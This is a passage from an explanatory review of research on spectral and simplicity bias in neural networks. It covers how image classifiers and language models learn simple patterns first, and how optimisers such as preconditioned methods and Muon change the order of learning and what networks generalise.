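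### Comparing reused data with fresh data

Image classifiers do fit their training sets, but the same reasoning may apply before then. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared pairs of identical networks. In each pair, one network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, while the other trained for the same number of steps on 5 million different images, seeing each once. To get enough images, the researchers generated CIFAR-like pictures with a diffusion model (an AI image generator) and labelled them with an accurate classifier.

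The Deep Bootstrap Framework compares a network that reuses a fixed set of training images with one that sees a hundred times as many distinct images. Training stopped for both when the first network reached 1 per cent training error, and each was scored by the average probability it gave to wrong classes on new images. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, the two scores were often within 3 percentage points of each other, so the extra images made little difference.

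On this account, a network generalises well if it learns quickly from fresh data before it has almost no training error left to reduce. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network and a fully connected network that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network predicted better. It also learned faster from unlimited fresh images, by about the same margin. Like the frequency explanation, the framework is based on the speed of learning, but it does not assume that low frequencies are what the network learns quickly.

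The two networks matched less closely with small samples and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The gap can be large in linear regression, and wherever test error rises during training, as in epoch-wise double descent. The loss on new images also differed drastically between the two networks, because the one that reused its data became overconfident. These results suggest that stopping early does little to improve the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images, since test performance is nearly flat once the training error is close to zero. There is more reason to stop early if the classifier's probabilities need to be reliable.

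### What language models learn first

If a language model's training ends with much still unlearned, the order in which it learns affects what it can do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 saved versions of language models from different points in training. The models used three different architectures and had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The study compared the probability that each model gave to a word with the word's n-gram probability, which is estimated by counting how often the word follows the n − 1 words before it. For n = 1, this is how common the word is.

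Early in training, the models' predictions agreed best with word frequency, then with 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to n = 5. As agreement with longer n-grams rose, agreement with shorter ones fell, and it fell most in the larger models. The order was nearly the same for different random starts and for transformers and two other kinds of network.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a consistent order in which language models learn skills. They tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, at about 20 points in the first trillion tokens (word pieces) of training, and recorded when each model first exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic came near the end.

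Liu and colleagues also built tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases the chained task emerged no earlier than its parts. Agreement between models dropped substantially when they defined emergence relative to each model's own best score. They argue that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task.

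Both studies show that training proceeds roughly from simple to complex, but neither measures function frequency. Word frequency is how often a word occurs in text. The two kinds of frequency are easy to confuse because language models learn common words first and networks in the sine-wave experiments learn low frequencies first.

Ordering patterns by n-gram length and ordering them by function frequency coincide in one case. A model that predicts each word by its overall frequency gives the same prediction in every context, so it is a constant function, with a function frequency of zero. The connection weakens with 2-grams, because the prediction depends only on the previous word but can change completely when that word changes. N-gram length is closer to the number of inputs on which a pattern depends, which Yang and Salman used to order patterns for networks whose inputs are all +1 or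 −1.

A more direct description is that networks learn the simple statistics of their data first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, calls this distributional simplicity bias. It cites work by Belrose and colleagues showing that n-gram frequencies are equivalent to moments (averages, correlations and their higher-order counterparts) of the vectors a model uses to represent words. Combette and colleagues similarly claim that networks learn fastest along the main directions in which their data vary, with low frequencies as a special case.

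Common patterns also appear in more training examples, so a network would learn them faster even if it had no preference for simplicity. The studies of language models do not separate these two causes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call for a science of training dynamics in *Position*, and judge that researchers studying simplicity bias are still assembling the mechanisms an explanation would need.

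## What do measurements on image classifiers show?

Several groups have tried to measure function frequency directly in image classifiers. Xu and colleagues point out that for a handwritten digit image of 784 pixels, trying only two frequencies per pixel would mean 2^784 combinations, or about 10^236.

Measuring along a few random directions can miss nearly all of a network's high frequencies, because a few special directions can hold them. Rahaman and colleagues proved that the Fourier transform of a ReLU network with d inputs falls with frequency k as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but only as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between its linear pieces. With 784 inputs, the exponents are 785 and 2. Every practical method therefore measures a proxy.

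### Comparing outputs with labels at the training images

Xu and colleagues used two methods. The first, projection, examines waves in one direction only. It takes a unit vector p, one of the ten label entries yⱼ (1 if image j belongs to that class and 0 otherwise), and computes

ŷ(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ exp(−i2πk p·xⱼ).

The same formula applies to the network's output, and the relative error at each frequency is defined as in the three-sine experiment. The image experiment uses the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most, as p.

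A fully connected tanh network with hidden layers of 400 and 200 units reached 96.3 per cent test accuracy on MNIST. A network with two convolutional layers followed by four hidden layers of 400 ReLU units reached 72 per cent on CIFAR-10. The labels of both data sets had most of their power at low frequencies, and both networks fitted those frequencies first. Results were similar for other directions and output classes.

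The second method, filtering, covers all directions at once but separates only low frequencies from high ones. It replaces each label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images,

y_low(xᵢ) = Σⱼ yⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ) / Σⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ), with G(x) = exp(−|x|²/2δ).

The remainder, y − y_low, is the high-frequency part. Suppose 80 per cent of the weight around an image of a 5 falls on 3s and 20 per cent on 5s. The low-frequency part of its label for "5" is then 0.2 and the high-frequency part is 0.8. Xu and colleagues split the network's output in the same way and tracked the relative error of each part for many values of δ. The low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error in a fully connected network on MNIST, and in a small convolutional network and the 16-layer VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

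This is good evidence that networks learn what neighbouring images have in common before they learn the exceptions, but it has two weaknesses. The errors are relative, which can make weak high frequencies look slow to learn, as in the networks of Ainslie and colleagues. Both methods also use the output only at the images in the data set. A network can fit the low frequencies first at the data points and still oscillate between them, as in the example of eight points on a circle.

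### Adding waves to the labels

Rahaman and colleagues put a wave of known frequency into the labels and watched when the network learned it. They took two classes of MNIST digits, with labels 0 and 1, and trained their six-layer ReLU network on

label + β sin(k‖x‖),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a list of pixel values. It is larger for digits with more ink, so a slow wave raises the labels of thin digits, say, and lowers those of thick ones. They then measured the error against clean labels on other images.

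Low-frequency noise raised the lowest validation loss reached during training more than high-frequency noise did. A larger amplitude for a low-frequency wave increased this minimum, because the network learned the wave as readily as the digits. With a high-frequency wave, the validation loss reached its minimum early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not the wave, and then rose. The amplitude of the high-frequency wave had little effect on the minimum. These results apply to a network that stops training at the minimum, and they agree with the filter formula for early stopping.

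A second test checked what the network had learned when the validation loss dipped. Rahaman and colleagues decomposed the network's output into the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, which resemble waves of increasing frequency, and added label noise that was strongest in the high-frequency ones. The network matched the true labels after about 200 steps, when the validation loss was lowest, and later fit the noise. The validation images were the training images with their clean labels restored, so the test shows that the network learned the true labels before it fit the noise, but not that it predicted well on new images.

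Xu and colleagues objected that the added noise contaminates the labels, and that the test covered only a fully connected network trained on the squared loss. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, removed the second limitation. They took a fraction S(x) of the probability away from the correct class and spread it evenly over all ten classes, where S(x) is a wave that varies between 0 and at most 1. If S = 0.3, the correct class gets 0.73 and each of the others 0.03. They compared the validation loss on clean labels with the loss on wavy ones to tell when a network had learned the wave.

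Six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with waves of frequency 0 to 0.1 all learned slow waves more easily. They fitted the slowest almost immediately and did not learn the fastest within 250 epochs. A frequency of 0.04 means one cycle per 25 units of distance, and two CIFAR-10 images typically lie 50 to 100 units apart. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily, and stronger weight decay delayed the learning of high frequencies.

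Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used the same method to connect function frequency with image frequency. They made the label oscillate with the strength of a striped pattern in the image, and kept the function frequency at 0.038 while they changed the width of the stripes. The networks learned the oscillation most readily when the stripes were broad, though not when the pattern was uniform. Broad patterns vary most in natural photographs, and the kernel formula of Karkada and colleagues gives the directions of greatest variance the largest eigenvalues. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also consider the convolutional design a possible cause, and their test does not separate its effect from that of image variance.

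### Disturbing the weights

Rahaman and colleagues also tested which frequencies a trained network keeps when its weights are changed. They trained the six-layer network on a function of a single variable rather than on images. The function was a sum of waves of equal height with frequencies from 10 to 50. They then moved all the weights a given distance in a random direction, took the Fourier transform of the output, and averaged over 100 directions. As the distance grew, the high frequencies faded much sooner than the low ones.

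Their explanation is that a network needs finely tuned weights to produce high frequencies. If all weights stay within fixed limits, the share of weight settings that give the output noticeable power above frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k². This would hold however the network found its weights, so it suggests that some of the preference for smooth functions exists before training starts.

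### Following the output from one image to another

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured the trained function between images, which none of the experiments above does. They blended one validation image gradually into another, fed the blends to the network, and recorded its predicted probabilities. They then took a discrete Fourier transform of these probabilities to find the frequencies along the path, and calculated the share of the total magnitude above a frequency of 0.05, which means waves that repeat more than once every 20 blends. To check the method, they applied it to functions of known frequency, and the share rose with the frequency.

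The CIFAR-10 measurements used 2,000 paths between images of the same class and 9,000 between images of different classes. The six networks' test accuracies ranged from 89.4 per cent for a narrow Wide-ResNet to 95.8 per cent for a PyramidNet. The more accurate networks had lower frequencies on paths within a class and higher frequencies on paths between classes.

Other ways of raising accuracy had the same effect:

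- training for longer,
- training on more images,
- better data augmentation, with the largest gain from RandAugment, which applies random geometric and lighting changes,
- self-distillation, in which a second network of the same design learns from the predictions of the first.

Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, widened the gap between the two kinds of path at mild strengths, but at high strengths it narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy.

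Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also examined ten ImageNet models, with accuracies from 64.3 to 81.7 per cent. During training, the gap between the two kinds of path widened in all ten. Frequencies within classes fell in the ResNets but rose in the CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. ResNet-50 had higher frequencies within classes whose images vary a lot, so varied classes seem to need a more complicated function.

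### Is smoother better?

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, networks that generalised better learned functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples. The higher overall frequencies count against the simple version of the frequency explanation, in which networks generalise because their functions contain few high frequencies.

The result makes sense for a classifier because the ideal output is constant within each class and jumps at the border, and a jump contains high frequencies. Blurring the border would make the network smoother but no more accurate. Baratin and colleagues had seen something similar in the kernel, whose top eigenfunctions came to trace the edge of the disk their network had to recognise.

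The measurements better fit the narrower claim that a good classifier changes little where images of one class lie and quickly in the gaps between classes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu also measured the late fall in high frequencies locally, close to training images. This preference depends on where the data are, so it is not a general preference for low frequencies. A fixed smooth kernel would penalise the sharp borders between classes.

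### The shape of the data

Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Many researchers assume that images lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. We can then measure a function's frequency either across the whole input space or along this surface.

Rahaman and colleagues studied the difference using points on a closed curve in the plane. The curve is a circle whose radius varies as 1 + ½ sin(2πLz), where z runs from 0 to 1 around the loop, giving a flower shape with L petals. The target was a sum of waves along the curve with frequencies from 20 to 200, sampled at 1,000 points. On the plain circle, the network learned the fast waves late, as usual. With more petals, the delay shrank and the network fitted the whole target more easily. The same happened when the network only had to classify points by whether a wave was high or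 low.

The length of the curve explains this. A circle of radius 1 is about 6.3 units around, so fitting 200 waves along it takes about 32 waves per unit of distance. A flower with 20 petals is about 41 units around, so the same 200 waves need only about 5 per unit. A function that varies fairly slowly across the plane can therefore complete many waves in one trip around the flower. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training points, did not consistently improve with more petals.

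*Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (Lavie and Ringel, 2024) gives an example in the other direction. The parity function varies as fast as any function can, but if it has an even number of inputs and they are always equal to each other, its output is always 1.

For real classifiers, this means that a high frequency between two classes need not be hard to learn, and that a low frequency across pixel space does not guarantee a simple function on photographs. It also complicates the path measurements. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a ship is the two images superimposed, which is unlike a real photograph, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that their paths leave the manifold. Two of Rahaman and colleagues' networks differed only in their initial weights. Both classified the points on a 20-petal flower almost perfectly, but they disagreed widely elsewhere.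 Measurements away from the data can therefore pick up differences that don't affect predictions on real data.

Nearly straight paths can also miss sharp changes. Rahaman and colleagues tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images, including adversarial ones, which had been altered slightly so that the network misclassified them. Between any two images that the network assigned to the same class, they found a path on which the prediction never changed. These paths were on average only 3 per cent longer than the straight line. Yet adversarial images exist only because the output changes abruptly close to ordinary photographs.

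### What the correlations can show

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues changed the training data or the method and observed the effect, rather than only comparing finished networks. Their experiments therefore show that better augmentation both raises accuracy and widens the frequency gap, but not that the wider gap raises accuracy.

Part of the trend may simply reflect accuracy. A path within a class joins two images with the same true label, so if the network misclassifies one of them, its output usually has to change along the path. If errors are independent, about 20 per cent of such paths have at least one misclassified end for the network with 89.4 per cent accuracy, and about 8 per cent for the one with 95.8 per cent. This difference alone would make the more accurate network look smoother within classes.

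Confidence could have a similar effect. Suppose the probability of a class rises along a path as 1/(1 + exp(−sx)), where x is the distance past the border and s is larger for a more confident classifier. The probability rises from 12 to 88 per cent over 4 units when s = 1 and over 40 units when s = 0.1. Both classifiers make the same decision at every point, but on a long path the wave of frequency 0.05 is more than 800 times as large when s = 1. Higher confidence also flattens the output inside a class, where the probability stays close to 1. A network could therefore show both trends by becoming more confident, without correcting any errors.

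Correlations are better evidence against an explanation than for it. Several changes that raised accuracy also raised the frequencies between classes, so fewer high frequencies do not always mean better prediction. To show that frequency causes good prediction, an experiment would have to change the frequencies while holding the rest of the network and its training fixed.

### Measurements on newer models

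In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the total rise and fall of a network's output along paths between training images, which closely tracks a Fourier-based measure of complexity. They trained small fully connected networks on four image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the usual classification task, accuracy did not correlate clearly with complexity. When the network had to output the class number as a single value, the more complex functions were more accurate. A 3 and an 8 look alike but their values are five apart, so the output has to change more sharply between similar images. Since both tasks used the same images, the best degree of smoothness depends on the target as well as the inputs. On house numbers, networks of equal complexity also differed in accuracy, so complexity does not capture the whole inductive bias.

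Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, OpenAI's family of models that match images with text. They argue that total variation cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. Instead, they blend one band of image frequencies at a time from one picture into another, measure how sensitive the output is to each band, and divide the sensitivity for the lowest band by that for the highest. The table gives this ratio for three models after further training on CIFAR-10.

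| Image encoder | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | Test accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 96.01 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 96.87 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 3.18 | 98.12 |

The ratio does not predict the order of accuracy, since ResNet-101 relies most on fine detail and is still more accurate than ResNet-50. It also concerns frequency in the image, not how rapidly the network's function varies. Chang and colleagues assume that relying on fine detail requires a rapidly varying function. This is plausible for photographs, but they do not test it.

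A further experiment changed the networks' preference for low image frequencies directly by replacing ReLU with a smoother activation. In ResNet-50 the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.39. Accuracy rose from 96.01 to 96.69 per cent, and from 90.20 to 92.30 per cent on a newer test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10. But accuracy under a standard adversarial attack fell from 41.21 to 26.59 per cent. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, a milder change worked best for the ResNets, and the vision transformer did best with a weaker preference for low frequencies than it started with. This experiment is closer to a causal test than the path measurements are, but a new activation changes much else in a network besides its frequency preference.

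Other recent work on vision models, such as *Beyond Compression* (2026), also deals with image frequency, so it does not test spectral bias. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) leaves open whether vision transformers share the bias of convolutional networks, but suggests theirs may be weaker. Chang and colleagues' ratio suggests it is stronger. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues included five transformers in their path measurements on ImageNet, and the gap between the two kinds of path widened in all five. But their test with waves in the labels, which shows the order of learning, covered only convolutional networks.

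## What happens when the order of learning is changed?

Several groups have deliberately changed the order in which networks learn frequencies and then examined the trained networks. This is a more direct test than measuring finished networks, but it isolates the effect of order only if the intervention changes nothing else. Geifman and colleagues' method meets this condition in the kernel regime, where it leaves the final function unchanged. Most other interventions also change the kernel or the network's output before training, or take the network out of the kernel regime.

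### A narrower activation

In the Ricker experiment described earlier, Xu and colleagues removed the usual order by narrowing the activation. For a bump of width a, the activation is

(π^(1/4) / 15a) · (1 − (x/a)²) · exp(−x²/2a²).

Its Fourier transform peaks at a frequency of √2/a, so making the bump a third as wide triples the peak frequency. The network with a = 0.3 ended with a smooth fit, and the one with a = 0.1 ended with an oscillating fit. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that spectral bias is necessary for good generalisation.

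Before training, the network's output was smooth with a = 0.3 but oscillated with a = 0.1. In the kernel regime, some of this initial oscillation would have survived training whatever order the frequencies were learned in. Training also made the oscillation larger, which suggests that the change it made to the output contained high frequencies. A narrow bump should have that effect, because it gives the kernel larger eigenvalues at high frequencies and so lowers their penalty.

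The experiment therefore changed the order of learning, the starting function and the penalty together, and the last two changes could produce the bad fit even if the order stayed the same. Geifmann and colleagues' proof for very wide networks contradicts the claim that spectral bias is necessary for generalisation.

### A different starting point

In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) changed the function a network computes before training. They sampled a slow wave, sin(πx), once per unit of x and trained a ReLU network on the samples. Starting from ordinary random weights, the network recovered the slow wave. They then trained the network on a fast wave, sin(10πx), before training it on the same samples of the slow wave. The network fitted the samples by adding the slow wave and left the fast one in place.

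The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring samples, so nothing in the training loss pushes the network to remove it.

A network with a Gaussian bump as its activation also recovered the slow wave if its initial output contained no frequencies above that of the wave. With a common choice of random initial weights, the output did contain higher frequencies, and the fit was bad. In fits to eight points from a sum of two waves, ReLU networks stayed smooth as layers were added, while networks with Gaussian or sine activations became more erratic and had more high-frequency power in their initial outputs.

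These networks still learned in the usual order. In a separate test on six waves, ReLU, Gaussian and sine networks all fitted the low frequencies first. *How Much does Initialization Affect Generalization?* (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2023) proves a weak form of spectral bias for any differentiable model trained by gradient flow. The speed at which training changes frequency k tends to zero as k grows, though the theorem does not establish how high a frequency has to be before it is slow. This result complicates the frequency explanation, because a network that is slow to learn high frequencies is also slow to remove the ones it starts with, so learning low frequencies first can preserve a bad fit.

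Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained nine standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, which raises the frequencies in the learned function. They then trained the same networks on the correct labels. All nine reached 100 per cent training accuracy with or without the first stage, but the first stage lowered test accuracy in every case. The table shows four of the networks, including those with the smallest and largest drops.

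| Network | Test accuracy from random weights, per cent | Test accuracy after training on shuffled labels, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.69 | 80.86 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.44 | 68.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.18 | 62.72 |
| ConvMixer | 86.72 | 49.33 |

The result is strong evidence that gradient training does not generalise from every starting point. It is weaker evidence about frequency, because memorising 50,000 wrong labels also changes a network's weights and features, and may change its tangent kernel. Any of these changes could lower its accuracy.

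### Preconditioning

Preconditioning changes the speeds of learning through the optimiser. Before each step, it multiplies the gradient by a matrix that enlarges the directions in which progress is slow. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime*, studied two classical versions, Gauss-Newton and Levenberg-Marquardt. Let J be the table whose rows are the training gradients ∇f(x₁) to ∇f(xₙ), and r the list of errors. Levenberg-Marquardt moves the weights along

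−(μI + JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ r,

where μ is a small positive number. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ then shrinks at the rate λ/(μ + λ) instead of λ. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent learns the first pattern 100 times as fast as the second. With μ = 0.01 the ratio is about 2. Gauss-Newton is the limit in which μ goes to zero, and it learns all patterns at the same rate, except that practical versions ignore patterns with eigenvalues below a cut-off.

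In the kernel regime, this changes the order but not the final function. The step above is algebraically identical to

−Jᵀ(μI + K)⁻¹ r,

because K = JJᵀ. Levenberg-Marquardt is thus a case of Geifmann and colleagues' method, with S = (μI + K)⁻¹.

A preconditioner that uses more than the training gradients can change the final function. Jiang and colleagues describe a debate over whether such optimisers are useful, and cite among its contributions a 2020 paper by Amari and colleagues, *When does preconditioning help or hurt generalization?* In the example of eight points on a circle, preconditioning can help or hurt. If the preconditioner equalises the eigenvalues of a kernel with λ = 1/k² over the whole circle, the result is the flat kernel. The flat kernel loses 99 per cent of the power of cos θ, whereas the original kernel loses 0.3 per cent, but it cuts the error due to noise from 66.7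 to 1 per cent of the noise variance. Its total error is lower only if the noise variance exceeds about 1.5 times the power of the target, and at that point it predicts no better than a constant zero.

If the preconditioner instead flattens only the frequencies above 1 and makes them small, the result is the kernel with frequency 1 raised. This kernel loses 0.8 per cent of the power of cos θ and has a noise error of 21.5 per cent. It beats the original kernel once the noise variance exceeds about 1 per cent of the target's power. Preconditioning of this kind therefore helps when it keeps the patterns that carry the signal strong and spreads the noise over many others, but hurts when it weakens the patterns that carry the signal.

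### Preconditioning outside the kernel regime

Jiang and colleagues first confirmed that the Gauss-Newton method affects the speed of learning. When they used it to train a small network on a sum of three waves sampled at 100 points, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at nearly the same rate. This advantage ended when the network left the kernel regime.

They then studied grokking. On MNIST with initial weights eight times their usual size, Levenberg-Marquardt shortened the delay before the network generalised, but the network ended with lower test accuracy than it did with ordinary optimisers. On modular addition with a small transformer, a version of Gauss-Newton raised validation accuracy sooner but stalled at 45 per cent, while Adam reached 100 per cent.

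After 2,000 steps of Levenberg-Marquardt on MNIST, switching to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, for 20,000 steps brought test accuracy up to or above the level that AdamW reached alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the preconditioned methods stay close to the kernel regime and learn few features. If so, their lower accuracy comes from too little feature learning and not from the missing order. The experiment supports this to some extent, because a network that began without the usual order still generalised well. However, the network presumably still learned in some order during the AdamW stage.

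### Strong modes first

A two-layer linear network is the simplest model in which the speed of learning changes as the weights do. It multiplies the input by one matrix and the result by another, with no activation between them. Its output is linear in the input, but the kernel changes during training because the two matrices are multiplied together.

Any matrix splits into modes. Each mode measures how far the input extends in one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes it out along one direction of the output. Let θ be the network's current singular value for a mode and λ the value that fits the data. We assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and that the initial weights are small, equal in the two layers and aligned with the modes. Then θ = uv, where u and v are the mode's strengths in the two layers, and its loss is ½(λ −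 uv)². Gradient flow gives

du/dt = v(λ − uv) and dv/dt = u(λ − uv).

Since u = v, the product changes at the rate 2θ(λ − θ). Choosing the unit of time so that the 2 disappears leaves

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

At first θ is tiny and grows exponentially at rate λ, so a strong mode becomes large much sooner than a weak one. Starting from θ = 0.001, a mode with λ = 4 reaches 95 per cent of its target after 2.8 units of time, when a mode with λ = 1 has reached only 2 per cent of its own. The weaker mode takes 9.9 units to reach 95 per cent. The loss falls in steps, with a plateau before each new mode is learned.

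Here, unlike in the kernel regime, the strength of the target sets the speed.

Learning singular modes from strongest to weakest can conflict with learning Fourier frequencies from lowest to highest. Every mode of a linear network is a straight-line function of the input, so no mode oscillates faster than another. Suppose a linear network receives sin x and sin 5x as inputs, scaled to unit variance, and has two outputs. If the first output must equal a large-amplitude wave of frequency 5 and the second a small-amplitude wave of frequency 1, gradient flow learns the frequency-5 wave first. The two orders agree when the strongest parts of a target are also its smoothest, which is plausible for natural images. The experiments on modes in the rest of this section test whether the path of training matters. They do not measure function frequency, so they bear on spectral bias only by analogy.

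### Muon learns modes in parallel

Muon is a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its model DeepSeek-V4. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole and, after adding momentum, makes all of the update's nonzero singular values approximately equal to 1. For example, singular values of 5, 1 and 0.01 would all become about 1.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which equalises the singular values exactly and has no momentum. In the linear network, u and v then grow at constant speed until the mode reaches its target, so in the same units of time

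dθ/dt = √θ until θ = λ.

All the modes grow together, and the weak ones reach their final values first because those values are smaller. The network learns faster because it skips the plateaus, but it no longer passes through a series of simpler solutions. On this problem both methods learn the same function, because the data determine every mode.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that the noise in small-batch gradients brings the sequence back. Suppose that the true gradient for a mode is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate has the right sign 54 per cent of the time, so the average step is 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.2, the average step is 0.16. Although each step has the same size, the average step is again proportional to the gradient. When the noise is large, and after a further change in the unit of time, the average dynamics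 become

dθ/dt = √θ (λ − θ).

The table compares the three rules for modes with λ = 4 and λ = 1, both starting from 0.001. The unit of time differs between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Training rule | Time for strong mode to reach 95% | Time for weak mode to reach 95% | Share of weak mode learned when strong reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.8 | 9.9 | 2% |
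| Spectral descent, no noise | 3.8 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Spectral descent, large noise | 2.2 | 4.3 | 65% |

Noise restores the order, but the order is much less pronounced than under gradient flow. Adding layers makes it more pronounced, because with L layers the factor √θ becomes θ^(1−1/L), which approaches the factor θ of the two-layer gradient flow as L grows. Jacobs and Burkholz found more distinct steps in simulations with real small batches than their formula predicts. They suggest this is because the formula treats the noise as equally strong in all directions, which is not true of real batch noise.

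### The same order with a different preference

When the data leave several exact fits open, two methods can both learn strong modes first and still choose different fits. Jacobs and Burkholz show this with diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient θⱼ of a linear model is a product of L weights. Starting from very small weights, the noisy version of spectral descent picks the exact fit that minimises

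Σⱼ |θⱼ|^(1+1/L).

Gradient flow from small weights minimises Σⱼ |θⱼ|, which favours fits with few nonzero coefficients. If the data require 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, gradient flow gives θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. The noisy method with two layers (L = 2) gives θ₁ ≈ 0.89 and θ₂ ≈ 0.22. With L layers it makes θ₁ 2^L times as large as θ₂, so with 20 layers θ₂ is practically zero.

One experiment trained a 20-layer network on data from a model with only five nonzero coefficients. Without noise, training reached a low loss but spread the weight over many coefficients and recovered the true ones badly. With small batches, or with artificial noise added to the full gradient, it found the sparse solution. Noise changed both the order of learning and the final solution, so the experiment does not show that the order determined the solution.

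Jacobs and Burkholz also measured the effective rank of the trained weight matrices in larger models, which is roughly the number of modes the matrices use. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks, and validation accuracy tended to fall as batches grew. For a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 per cent. This increase was much larger than the variation between runs, but too small to suggest a large difference in what the model learned.

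### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether learning features in parallel matters when a data set contains a misleading shortcut. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit. A small convolutional network could then classify the training images by the digit's shape or the pixel's position. To find out which it used, they tested it on plain digits and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

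With stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit for longer, and on the conflicting images it ended up following the digit more often than the pixel. With Muon, it began to rely on the pixel earlier and ended up following the pixel more often. Linear classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer could detect both features throughout training under either optimiser, so the networks differed in how much they relied on each feature.

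The brightness of the pixel determined which optimiser did better on plain digits. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy because it learned the stronger feature, the digit, first. When the pixel was bright, it was the stronger feature, and Muon did better because it learned the digit at the same time as the pixel. On the conflicting images, the pattern held when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images had the pixel. These are peak accuracies, so reaching them requires stopping training at the right moment.

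Function frequency may also matter. To use a faint pixel, a classifier has to change its answer over a small change in brightness, which requires a higher function frequency than using a bright pixel. Spectral bias would therefore also predict that gradient descent neglects the faint pixel, and the test cannot separate this effect from that of mode strength.

### Unseen combinations

The routing task in Dragutinović and colleagues leaves part of the question unanswered. A linear network has seven input sources and seven output destinations, each with its own layer, and they all share one hidden layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and the network must turn a given number into the same output vector for every source and destination. Training covers only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

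Stochastic gradient descent produced the right function for all 49 pairs. Spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 training pairs just as well but failed on most of the others. Its hidden layer used many modes, while the one trained with stochastic gradient descent used about four, the number the task needs.

Under gradient descent, a representation that all the sources share grows faster than one that serves a single training pair, because it receives gradients from every pair. Growth is proportional to current strength, so its lead keeps growing. Spectral descent gives both representations the same step size, so the shared one has no advantage.

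Here, changing how fast the network learns different solutions did change the final function. The kernel-regime proof does not rule this out, because it does not cover networks that learn features. The result also shows that batch noise cannot always be relied on to prevent memorisation. Each training batch held only 14 examples, one for each pair, so the gradients were noisy, but spectral descent still memorised the pairs.

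The result of a similar test on a small transformer is less robust. The model learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it counted in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it could not. The model failed to learn the unseen step with either optimiser when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced the squared loss with the cross-entropy loss that language models use, added layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally contain.

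With the same model, plain AdamW also failed on the unseen step. Dragutinović and colleagues then kept AdamW but switched on the weights in stages, starting with one attention head (one of the parallel units that select which earlier inputs to use) and adding the second later. The network learned the unseen step better this way. Presenting the training steps to Muon in stages did not help under any of four schedules. Staging the weights came closer to changing only the order of learning, because the data, the optimiser and the final architecture stayed the same. However, it also restricted what the network could represent early in training, and its success varied greatly with the learning rate.

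## Do networks generalise without gradient descent?

Experiments that change the order of learning usually change something else too. A more drastic test, called guess and check, removes gradient descent altogether. It draws all of a network's weights at random, tests whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and repeats until one does. Each draw is independent of the last, so there is no order of learning. If the networks it finds predict as well as networks trained by gradient descent, we do not need spectral bias, or any other effect of gradient descent, to explain generalisation.

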